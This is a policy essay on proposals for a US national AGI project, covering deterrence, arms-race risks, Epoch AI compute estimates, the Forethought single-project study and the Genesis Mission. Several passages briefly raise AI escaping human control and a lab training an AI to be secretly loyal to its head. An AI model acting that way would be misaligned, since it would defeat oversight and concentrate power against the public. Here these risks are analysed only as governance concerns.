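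A saboteur would also have trouble choosing a target. In 2026 American AI companies were using computers at many sites and could copy a model or a new algorithm between them. An attack on one site might destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips but leave the research intact, while attacking all of them would be close to starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large attack on many data centres at the top of their ladder of escalation, alongside threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

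Progress is also hard to see from outside. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, which the public knows only because Anthropic disclosed it. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, calls the threshold of AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". If developers cannot tell when they have crossed it, a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to be able to.

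Accelerating progress makes it harder for a rival to time an attack. If capability doubles every month and the rival takes four months to notice and decide to attack, the project will be 16 times as capable by the time the attack comes. To be safe, the rival would have to strike earlier, when it has less evidence and is more likely to be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce this risk with inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm what a data centre is doing without revealing its secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a response by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also thought MAIM needed changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence.

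MAIM is therefore a better argument against a national project than a plan for keeping the peace. If China were frightened enough to try to stop an American project, the attempt would be dangerous even if China was unsure it would succeed.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by accepting the advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument. They argue that if superintelligence would be decisive, a race to build it is more dangerous than its supporters admit.

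War is the first danger they discuss. A state that expects its rival to make its nuclear deterrent useless has a reason to attack before that happens. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because a project would need huge amounts of electricity, equipment and staff.
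- China might think it could win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the lead that Aschenbrenner hoped to spend on making the systems safe.

If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, China can keep up using research the US paid for, but if American security is good enough to stop them, China has more reason to use force.

Losing control of the system is also a greater danger if being first would be decisive. An AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and a lead would become decisive only if capabilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to test safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a risk of losing control above 10%. By their account, Arthur Compton, who had warned of a German bomb, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic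 test would ignite the atmosphere.

The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that whoever controlled an AI that could overpower China could also overpower Congress and the courts. A project meant to protect democracy from a Chinese dictatorship might put a few Americans in a position to end democracy at home.

Advocates can avoid much of this argument by claiming less. If they think AGI would give the United States a strong economy and better cyber defences but leave China's nuclear deterrent intact, their case for racing is weaker, but so is China's reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology. Their argument works best against people who, like Aschenbrenner, promise complete dominance.

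### Whether China would match American restraint

Katzke and Futerman put numbers on their view that both countries would prefer joint restraint to a race. Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that China holds back. The United States can then expect 10p points from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. On these numbers, restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so the United States would not need to trust China very much.

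The result depends on invented numbers. If a country that raced alone got 11 points instead of 2, it would always do better by racing. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which restraint fails. In it, US officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%. Changing their minds would require making it safer to trust China or showing that the system was harder to control than they thought.

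Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic about a voluntary halt than Katzke and Futerman. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that a treaty would treat as a reason to stop. They also argue that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on. They think an agreement needs the threat of sabotage behind it. Katzke and Futerman think a shared understanding of the danger might be enough, with moderately good verification.

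Katzke and Futerman's case for verification relies on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology isn't used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would be using superintelligence yet. They acknowledged that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

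The first condition already looked weaker in 2026. The companies building the largest data centres also sell AI to millions of customers, and progress towards automated research is gradual. An inspector could count the chips at a site, but would need records like those Anthropic used for its index to find out whether AI was doing 26% of the research there or all of it. Companies and governments both have reasons to keep such records private.

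Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a laboratory that paused alone would only change who was in the lead. It wanted a system that would let several laboratories in several countries slow down together and check on each other. The same objection applies to a country that pauses alone, but a national project doesn't avoid the problem of trust, and it makes mistrust more dangerous if China responds with its own. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of a talk by Mitre, reports his warning that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. A programme to get a wonder weapon before China does would address his first problem but risk worsening his fifth, instability.

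## What a national project would add to private spending

A national project might be worth the danger of provoking China if it brought AGI much sooner or kept it much safer from theft. But companies now spend so much on AI that public money would add little. In 2026 the four largest spenders planned to invest more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, scaled to the size of today's economy. The government could probably save more time by making companies pool their chips, which by one estimate would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. A project that took two years to set up would still come too late if companies reached AGI by 2028.

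### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated that a national project could carry out a training run of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took and 500 times as many as the largest run at the time. Epoch AI assumed that the government would start the project, that companies would hand over their AI computers, and that spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

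One version of the calculation has the project buy its own chips. It takes NASA's peak share of GDP, 0.8%, which was $244 billion a year in 2025, and spends 80% of it on hardware for three years. An Nvidia H100 chip provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar of its price, and Epoch AI expected that figure to improve by 30% a year. It doubled the speed because developers can train with less precise numbers, and assumed that chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. For a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this gives:

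0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The Manhattan Project's own share, 0.4%, would buy half as much.

The other version pools the chips that American companies would buy anyway, so it would need hardly any public money for chips. Epoch AI extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and expected hardware spending of about $230 billion a year, enough to buy the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which together could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. It expected companies to spend about as much on their own as a project on NASA's scale would.

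Without a project, Epoch AI had expected a training run of this size around the end of the decade, so it estimates that a project would bring the run forward by about two years. Pooling computing power would by itself give the largest developer four to five times as much. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so pooling alone would save slightly more than a year.

On Aschenbrenner's trend, better algorithms contribute as much to effective compute as added computing power does. A two-year gain in computing power would therefore bring AGI about one year closer, and the one-year gain from pooling would bring it about six months closer. The real gain could be somewhat larger, because researchers with more chips can also test more new algorithms.

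### Power and other assumptions

Epoch AI estimated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Epoch AI thought the government could direct enough of it to one place. Alternatively, the project could expand a site such as Abilene in Texas and draw on neighbouring power plants.

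The 7.4-gigawatt estimate may be much too low. A server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, so 27 million of the chips would draw about 38 gigawatts, including an extra tenth for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumed that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and two years of that would cut the total to about 19 gigawatts. To get down to 7.4 gigawatts, Epoch AI seems to have also assumed that a chip working at 40% of its theoretical speed draws only 40% of its power, but real chips draw considerably more. If the project needed 15 gigawatts, the new gas plants would not supply enough power.

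Epoch AI itself raised other doubts. A war over Taiwan, which might prompt a national project, could cut off the supply of chips, and a huge government order could raise their price. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before each big increase in scale, and they cannot do all of these runs at once. This may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

### The Manhattan Project's share in 2026

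US GDP was running at $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* (FRED). It grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That brings it to about $33 trillion a year, and 0.4% of that is $132 billion.

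Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion, close to the $725 billion the four had planned in the spring. The total is about 2.2% of GDP, or five and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Each of the four planned to spend more than that peak share, which would be about $132 billion today. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and gives a total of as much as $828 billion.

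These totals include spending on buildings abroad and on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. But less than a fifth of the four companies' spending would have to go to AI in the United States to match the Manhattan Project's share.

An extra $132 billion a year would raise the four companies' spending by about 18%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* similarly projected that the leading company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027 without any national project. At these rates, an 18% increase takes about seven weeks.

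Epoch AI's version in which the project buys its own chips also looks weaker for a project that starts now. Suppose the government spent 0.8% of GDP, now $264 billion, each year from 2027 to 2029, for a total of almost $800 billion. With cheaper chips, the same formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2029. That would only roughly match the leading company, because the largest private run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029 if it kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025.

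### If investors lose patience

Public money would matter more if private money ran out, and there were signs of strain in late 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after reporting its results. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

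If the four halved their spending, $132 billion from the government would fill more than a third of the gap. That is a reasonable case for a federal programme to buy computing capacity in a downturn, though such a programme would not require a government laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the credible causes of a slowdown, but argues that current growth in computing power can continue until 2030.

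The companies were still planning to spend more. The Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) gives a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies in the summer, and none planned to cut their AI budget. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded supply. Late deliveries of capacity from other companies had held back Microsoft's spending, and more money would not have fixed those delays.

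### Help other than money

A national project could pool many chips, since Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI computing power is still outside the leading laboratories. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the world as a whole, which reduces the gain from pooling. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company's share of the total would grow 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, if pooling would have multiplied the leader's computing power by 4.5 in mid-2025, it would only double it in mid-2027, which is worth about seven months. Pooling would also take chips away from cloud customers whose payments help to finance new data centres. Some of the chips would be hard to use together, because software written for Nvidia's chips needs a lot of work to run on Google's.

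*Power and permits.* Federal help with power and permits could save time wherever a data centre is waiting for electricity. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, while a large power plant takes years. But federal land and faster permits help only where land or permits are the problem, and at Abilene the shortage was of gas turbines.

A DX rating, which gives an order top priority with suppliers, could get the project turbines sooner, but the country may gain nothing if that delays the company closest to AGI. Epoch AI suggests that the government could also requisition electricity under the Defense Production Act. Congress let the act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953, so outright seizure would probably need a new law. Presidents can still direct how companies allocate scarce materials and services.

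*Security against theft.* Better security doesn't speed up research, and may slow it if researchers have to use isolated computers and get approval to share results. But it can protect a lead. If China is seven months behind and steals the best American model, the lead may disappear immediately. Preventing that theft would be worth about as much as the seven months gained from pooling. Better security would not stop Chinese developers from training on the answers of models that American companies sell. A project could prevent that only by keeping its best model off the market and losing the revenue.

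### The time it takes to start

A national project can bring AGI forward only if it is operating before companies would build it anyway. First, Congress would have to pass a law and provide money, and officials would need to negotiate contracts, choose sites and find electricity. Staff would need security clearances, which often take many months. Foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the AI workforce, ordinarily cannot get them.

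Earlier government efforts give a rough idea of the delay. Two years after the congressional commission asked for an AGI programme, Congress had not created one. After listing Savannah River as a possible AI site, the Energy Department took 15 months to choose a company to negotiate with. Even with wartime powers, the Manhattan Project took two and a half years from the creation of its Army district to the first shipments of plutonium from Hanford.

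Suppose Congress decides in January 2027 to start a project, and the pooled computers are ready two years later. Trial runs and the main training run take another six months, so the first result comes in July 2029. Suppose also, generously, that more computing power is enough to produce AGI, and that pooling brings AGI forward by a year.

If companies would reach AGI in March 2028, the month OpenAI has set as its target for an automated AI researcher, the project would save no time. It might delay AGI if the best researchers spend 2027 moving to a secure site. A much faster project that reached AGI by January 2028 would save two months.

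If companies would reach AGI in January 2035, the project would reach it a year earlier, in January 2034. At $132 billion a year, it would spend more than $900 billion to gain that year. Congress could wait until January 2031 to decide and still gain the same year, since the project would have its first result by July 2033. If AGI took until 2035 because researchers lacked an important idea, a larger training run might not help.

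On these assumptions, the case for starting immediately is therefore strongest if companies would otherwise reach AGI between July 2030 and a year or two later. The project would gain less than a full year if they would get there sooner, and Congress could safely wait if they would take longer. An advocate who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028 needs a different reason for a project, such as better control over the final stage.

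### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether the government should take control of that stage by merging the laboratories. It concludes that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad. Its tentative best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

Aschenbrenner had already given many of the arguments for a single project. It would end the race between American companies, and it could use part of a lead over China to work on safety. Pooling chips might lengthen that lead. A single project would also have fewer systems to protect from spies, and more money and government expertise to protect them.

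Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. Regulation could restrain competing companies, and competition sometimes makes them safer, for instance when they look for faults in each other's products. A merger could slow American research through bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. It could also lead China to merge its own laboratories, or to blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. And if politicians had promoted the project to the public as a way to beat China, it would be hard to pause, even with a long lead.

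On security, Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but a more attractive target. It would do more to keep dangerous models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the means and motive to keep trying. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies, though Forethought says its authors are not experts on this.

The main risk it describes is that a single project would make it easier for a few people to seize power in the United States. Competing laboratories have the technical knowledge to notice if one of them trains an AI to be secretly loyal to that laboratory's head. They also have a commercial reason to sell their best systems widely, which keeps others from falling too far behind. A single project would lack both checks and would work closely with the White House. Officials could write rules to replace these checks,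 such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but they could also change those rules later, whereas companies have to keep competing or lose their customers.

Forethought lists several ways in which it might be wrong. A merger could lengthen the American lead after all if China lacks the chips to respond, which looks more likely in late 2026 than when Forethought wrote, because China's chip shortage is severe. A merger would also look better if only a single project could be made secure, or if Congress proved unable to regulate several. People who think AI is very likely to escape human control may accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do.

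Some advocates say that a merger will happen anyway, so the government should prepare a good one. Forethought accepts that early preparation would be better in that case, but does not think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. The Pentagon works closely with several competing contractors. To keep one company from getting too far ahead, the government could require the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. On Aschenbrenner's trend of tenfold growth a year, that would keep the rivals about a year behind.

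Forethought also suggests a compromise in which a central project does only the initial large-scale training and the safety tests. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would keep much of the benefit of pooled chips while leaving the public a choice of suppliers. It would also give Chinese developers more models to copy, so advocates who mainly want a longer lead over China would have reason to oppose it.

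## The Genesis Mission and a Manhattan Project comparison without an AGI date, 2025–2026

In November 2025 President Trump started the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. People can support the programme without believing that AGI is near, or even possible.

### Wright's comparison and the AI Action Plan

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had already made the Manhattan Project comparison in April 2025, when he offered companies federal land for data centres. The offer included no date for AGI. The comparison suited his department, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, still owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, and maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

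*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. On that view, a country leads by having the most chips, companies and users, whether or not anyone builds AGI. The National Security Commission on AI reasoned similarly in 2021. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission summarizes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. The summary mentions neither AGI nor a date by which the race would end.

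The plan also recommended building "world-class" scientific datasets. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) describes the mission as a significant expansion of that idea.

### The executive order of November 24, 2025

In his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump wrote that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence, mention China, or forecast what AI will be able to do by a given year. Trump called this a "pivotal moment" but did not explain why starting five years later would be too late.

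The Energy Department's main task under the order is to build an American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal datasets, AI agents, simulation software and robotic laboratories. The department would also train scientific foundation models. These are large models that learn from a field's data and that researchers can adapt to many questions in it.

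A chemist using the platform to look for a better battery material might start with a model trained on decades of measurements, which would suggest a thousand compounds. A supercomputer would simulate them and rule out most, and robots would make and test the remaining twenty. The results would go back into the model, which would suggest the next batch. None of these steps needs a machine with human-level intelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold changed biology by predicting the shapes of proteins, even though it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

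In the order, Trump promised "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which could cover more than this. The platform's computers must also be able to train large models, so a later administration could use them for general AI. But the models Trump ordered are "domain-specific".

He gave the department five deadlines in the first year:

| Days after the order | Date in 2026 | Task |
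|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 | February 22 | List the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 | March 24 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | July 22 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 | August 21 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

Officials can meet the first four deadlines by making lists, plans and reviews. Robert Kahn complained at DARPA in the 1980s that nobody could schedule a discovery, and Trump's order sets no deadline for one. The energy secretary only has to "seek" the demonstration, and only if Congress has provided the money.

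The department released 26 challenges in February 2026, according to Skinner (2026), and the list later grew to 33. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, searching more than 150 petabytes of NASA's data, and designing and certifying parts for nuclear weapons faster. A microelectronics challenge could also help AI developers because it aims for more efficient chips.

### What doubling scientific productivity would take

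The order contains no target for scientific results, but the Energy Department announced the same day, in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), that the mission would "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade".

Officials have described the mission's target in different ways. At the launch, the White House wrote of dramatically expanding the productivity of federal research. Its *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave the aim as doubling the country's research output. Spending twice as much could also double output without any gain in productivity. A year after the launch, Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, said he wanted to double the productivity of the $1 trillion that the whole country spends on research and development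 each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, which is demanding because productivity seems to be falling. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that US research productivity halves about every 13 years, as new ideas take more researchers to find. If that decline continued for a decade, productivity would fall to about 59% of today's level. To double today's level instead, AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be.

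The White House also starts from the claim that science has stalled, citing falling drug approvals and the need for more researchers to produce the same results. The first example is doubtful, since the Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about twice as many as in a typical year of the 2000s. The second agrees with Bloom's estimate.

The target implies a forecast that by about 2035 AI will be good enough, and scientists will use it widely enough, to save roughly half the work of research. If AI did half of every project instantly, a researcher could finish twice as many projects in the same time. In February 2026 Gil predicted a much larger gain, a hundredfold acceleration of research, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), which reports no date for it. The two figures are compatible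 if the hundredfold gain applies to only some steps. A clinical trial still has to wait for patients to get better or worse, so the robotic laboratories matter as much to the target as the models do.

A forecast of AGI within a few years would imply a much larger gain than a doubling by 2035. Aschenbrenner expected the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers soon after 2027. Dario Amodei has written that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speedup. Anyone in the Energy Department who shared these views in 2025 would have found that target very unambitious, unless they thought slow experiments would limit progress. The target fits better with an expectation that AI will keep improving as a tool.

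The mission also depends much less on the other premises behind an AGI project. A cure for a childhood cancer is worth as much to Americans if Chinese scientists also find one. The government's contribution is also clearer than it would be in a race to AGI, because it owns laboratories, scientific instruments and classified nuclear data that no company can buy.

Officials have given dates for particular technologies. In March 2026 Gil told Axios to expect quantum computers that aren't prone to error by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s (Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026)). But the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration signing $1 billion supercomputer deal to advance nuclear power* reports that Wright was confident AI supercomputers would help make fusion a viable alternative before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The overall target is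 harder for outsiders to check than these dates, because the department has not settled on a measure of scientific productivity. Gil and two laboratory directors declined in November 2026 to define success by any single result. The annual reports that Trump ordered will count publications, among other things, but AI makes papers easier to write, so their number could double without science improving.

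### Computers that came before the order

Some of the mission's main achievements began before it existed. On October 27, 2025, four weeks before Trump signed the order, the Energy Department announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge, called Lux and Discovery (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025). The chip designer AMD and the computer maker HPE would supply them, with more than $1 billion of public and private money, according to MeriTalk. Under the deal for Lux, which Wright called a "new commonsense approach to computing partnerships", the government and the companies share the machine's computing power. The department expected this to cut the time needed to build a supercomputer from years to months, and Lux was running in less than a year. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the mission's first anniversary lists Lux as a major milestone.

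The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes a similar arrangement for two machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia said the larger one, Solstice, would have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips, roughly equivalent to 250,000 H100s. That is about a twentieth of the computing power Epoch AI expects at OpenAI's campus in New Mexico by the end of 2028. Solstice would be a very large computer for science, but it would not put the government ahead of the companies in a race to AGI.

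Those companies are also the mission's partners. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were on its list of collaborators at launch, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* (2025). The Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025 and set up a consortium to pool expertise in February 2026. The consortium had about 70 members by November.

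### Money announced and money appropriated

Trump's order committed no money, and in seven places it makes the work depend on what Congress appropriates. An official who briefed reporters at the launch said the government would use its existing resources and expected partners and Congress to invest increasing amounts later, according to a report carried by Newswav.

Congress has offered less money than the White House wanted. By the mission's first anniversary, it had not passed a fiscal year 2027 budget for the mission, and both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft allowed about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A stopgap law due to expire on December 11 kept the department at 2026 funding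 levels. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP today would require about $132 billion a year, about 280 times the amount in the Senate draft.

In December 2025, the Department of Energy committed more than $320 million to AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, according to GovConWire. In March 2026, the department offered $293 million for research projects and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

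In June, Japan became the Genesis Mission's first foreign partner. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) describes the deal as a $1 billion information-sharing partnership. CoinGeek, which mostly covers digital currency, cites a report by the news agency UPI that Japan would pay $500 million of that.

On July 22, 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies. Its release does not break the total down by agency, but *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives some of the amounts. The Energy Department would provide over $250 million for research awards, and NASA expected to contribute over $100 million in the next few years. The Defense Department planned over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. These add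 up to about $1.85 billion, well under half of the total, and most of that was for a budget year that had not yet begun. Even if all $5 billion is new money, the four biggest technology companies planned to invest that much about every two and a half days in 2026.

On October 8, at a White House science summit in Washington, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in software and computing credits rather than cash. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the White House did not explain over what period the credits would arrive, how agencies would divide them or how their value was calculated. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion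 Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that Nvidia's contribution covers five years. If the companies valued the credits at list prices, providing them may cost much less than $2.4 billion.

October's $2.4 billion total probably also includes much of what companies had already pledged. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from partners, including some direct funding. The two figures add up to more than $3.2 billion, but in November the department put the partners' total contributions at $2.5 billion.

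By the time of the summit, officials had started calling AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and he had just named the head of a separate Super Intelligence Force. Despite its title, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announces 18 more projects in AI for science, bringing the total to 297. The department's anniversary fact sheet describes the 2025 order as a plan to harness "Super Intelligence", although Trump had written "artificial intelligence". Someone who reads only the later documents could easily conclude that in 2025 the government launched a project to build superintelligence.

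### Urgency without matching funds

Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted at the launch that Trump had not defined a budget, and that federal agencies had just made massive cuts to research grants. The mission's target concerns the whole country's research, so if productivity doubled while the amount of research fell by half, the country would make no more discoveries than before. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. But he told FedScoop in November 2026, "We are limited by funding."

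A small budget is less of a problem for this programme than it would be for a race to AGI, because the programme can start small and grow if it works, while a race effort too small to win may gain nothing. If the mission raised the productivity of the country's $1 trillion in research by only 0.1%, the gain would be worth $1 billion a year, about twice the Senate's figure. But the budget makes the comparison with the Manhattan Project look exaggerated, since a government that saw a wartime emergency would be unlikely to wait for the next year's spending bill.

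### Tooze's objection and the administration's answer

The economic historian Adam Tooze argued in the Financial Times in autumn 2026 that the Manhattan Project comparison is unhelpful. He thinks it appeals to the White House because it sounds urgent and tragic but reassuring, since brilliant scientists served a just cause and took the moral questions seriously. He objects that the people in charge of AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials ran the Manhattan Project. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for the pace of development to be regulated, people immediately suspected them of protecting their market position.

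Tooze also sees a contradiction in the administration's use of the Manhattan Project as a model. The project was state-run industrial policy and began an era of publicly funded research at large universities, a system he says Trump and Elon Musk strongly oppose. AI came out of Silicon Valley after research spending had moved from the government to companies. The companies first funded it with their own cash, and the race to AGI then brought in money from Wall Street.

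Tooze is right about who leads, though companies such as DuPont also did much of the work on the atomic bomb. The projects differ more in who decides and who owns the results. The government kept the patents from DuPont's work, whereas research teams in the Genesis Mission usually keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Tooze overlooks them when he claims that the kind of existential danger people now discuss in Silicon Valley entered the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb.

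His criticism applies better to the race to AGI than to the Genesis Mission. Officials choose the mission's scientific problems, and public laboratories provide much of the data and equipment. But companies supply many of the chips and models, and they are the largest group of participants in the first 278 projects, with 157 companies to 142 universities. The government may have little control over a company that decides its paying customers need its computers more. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* said it was unclear how the companies would reserve capacity for scientists when demand was already so high.

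The administration has defended the comparison as being about mobilisation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July 2026 that "America's greatest scientific achievements have been born of national mobilizations" and that new institutions had accompanied them. At the launch he had called the mission the largest marshalling of the government's scientific resources since Apollo. Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, bases the comparison on urgency, citing tougher global competition and rapid advances in AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*.

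Officials do not see the companies' role as a weakness. In a July 2026 report on federal science policy, Kratsios argued that large private investment was one of the changes that called for a new way of funding research, with less reliance on "a narrow set of legacy institutions". This partly concedes Tooze's point, because those institutions include the universities that grew on federal money after the war. Gil says that he wanted private companies involved from the beginning, but that the mission cannot reach the scale he wants unless Congress makes it "their own". He told Axios that his work would outlast changes in politics only if Congress put more money into research and passed a bipartisan law making the mission permanent.

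## Superintelligence as a government aim and the calls to slow down, 2026

In the summer of 2026, people who expected AI to advance very quickly began using that forecast to argue against racing. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, and then several of the companies' heads, said that AI was starting to build its own successors and that the world needed a way to slow this down. President Trump answered that the United States had to win. In the autumn he made leadership in "super intelligence" an official aim and put four officials in charge of it.

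### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for "automated AI development".

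In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz read the letter, which did not ask for any delay, as a request to prepare for a possible slowdown and a sign that many employees expected automated research to accelerate soon. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, and a slowdown could make those shares less valuable. The letter is therefore somewhat better evidence of what they believe than a chief executive's forecast to investors, though they could still be wrong. The request also gives no date against which their expectation could be checked.

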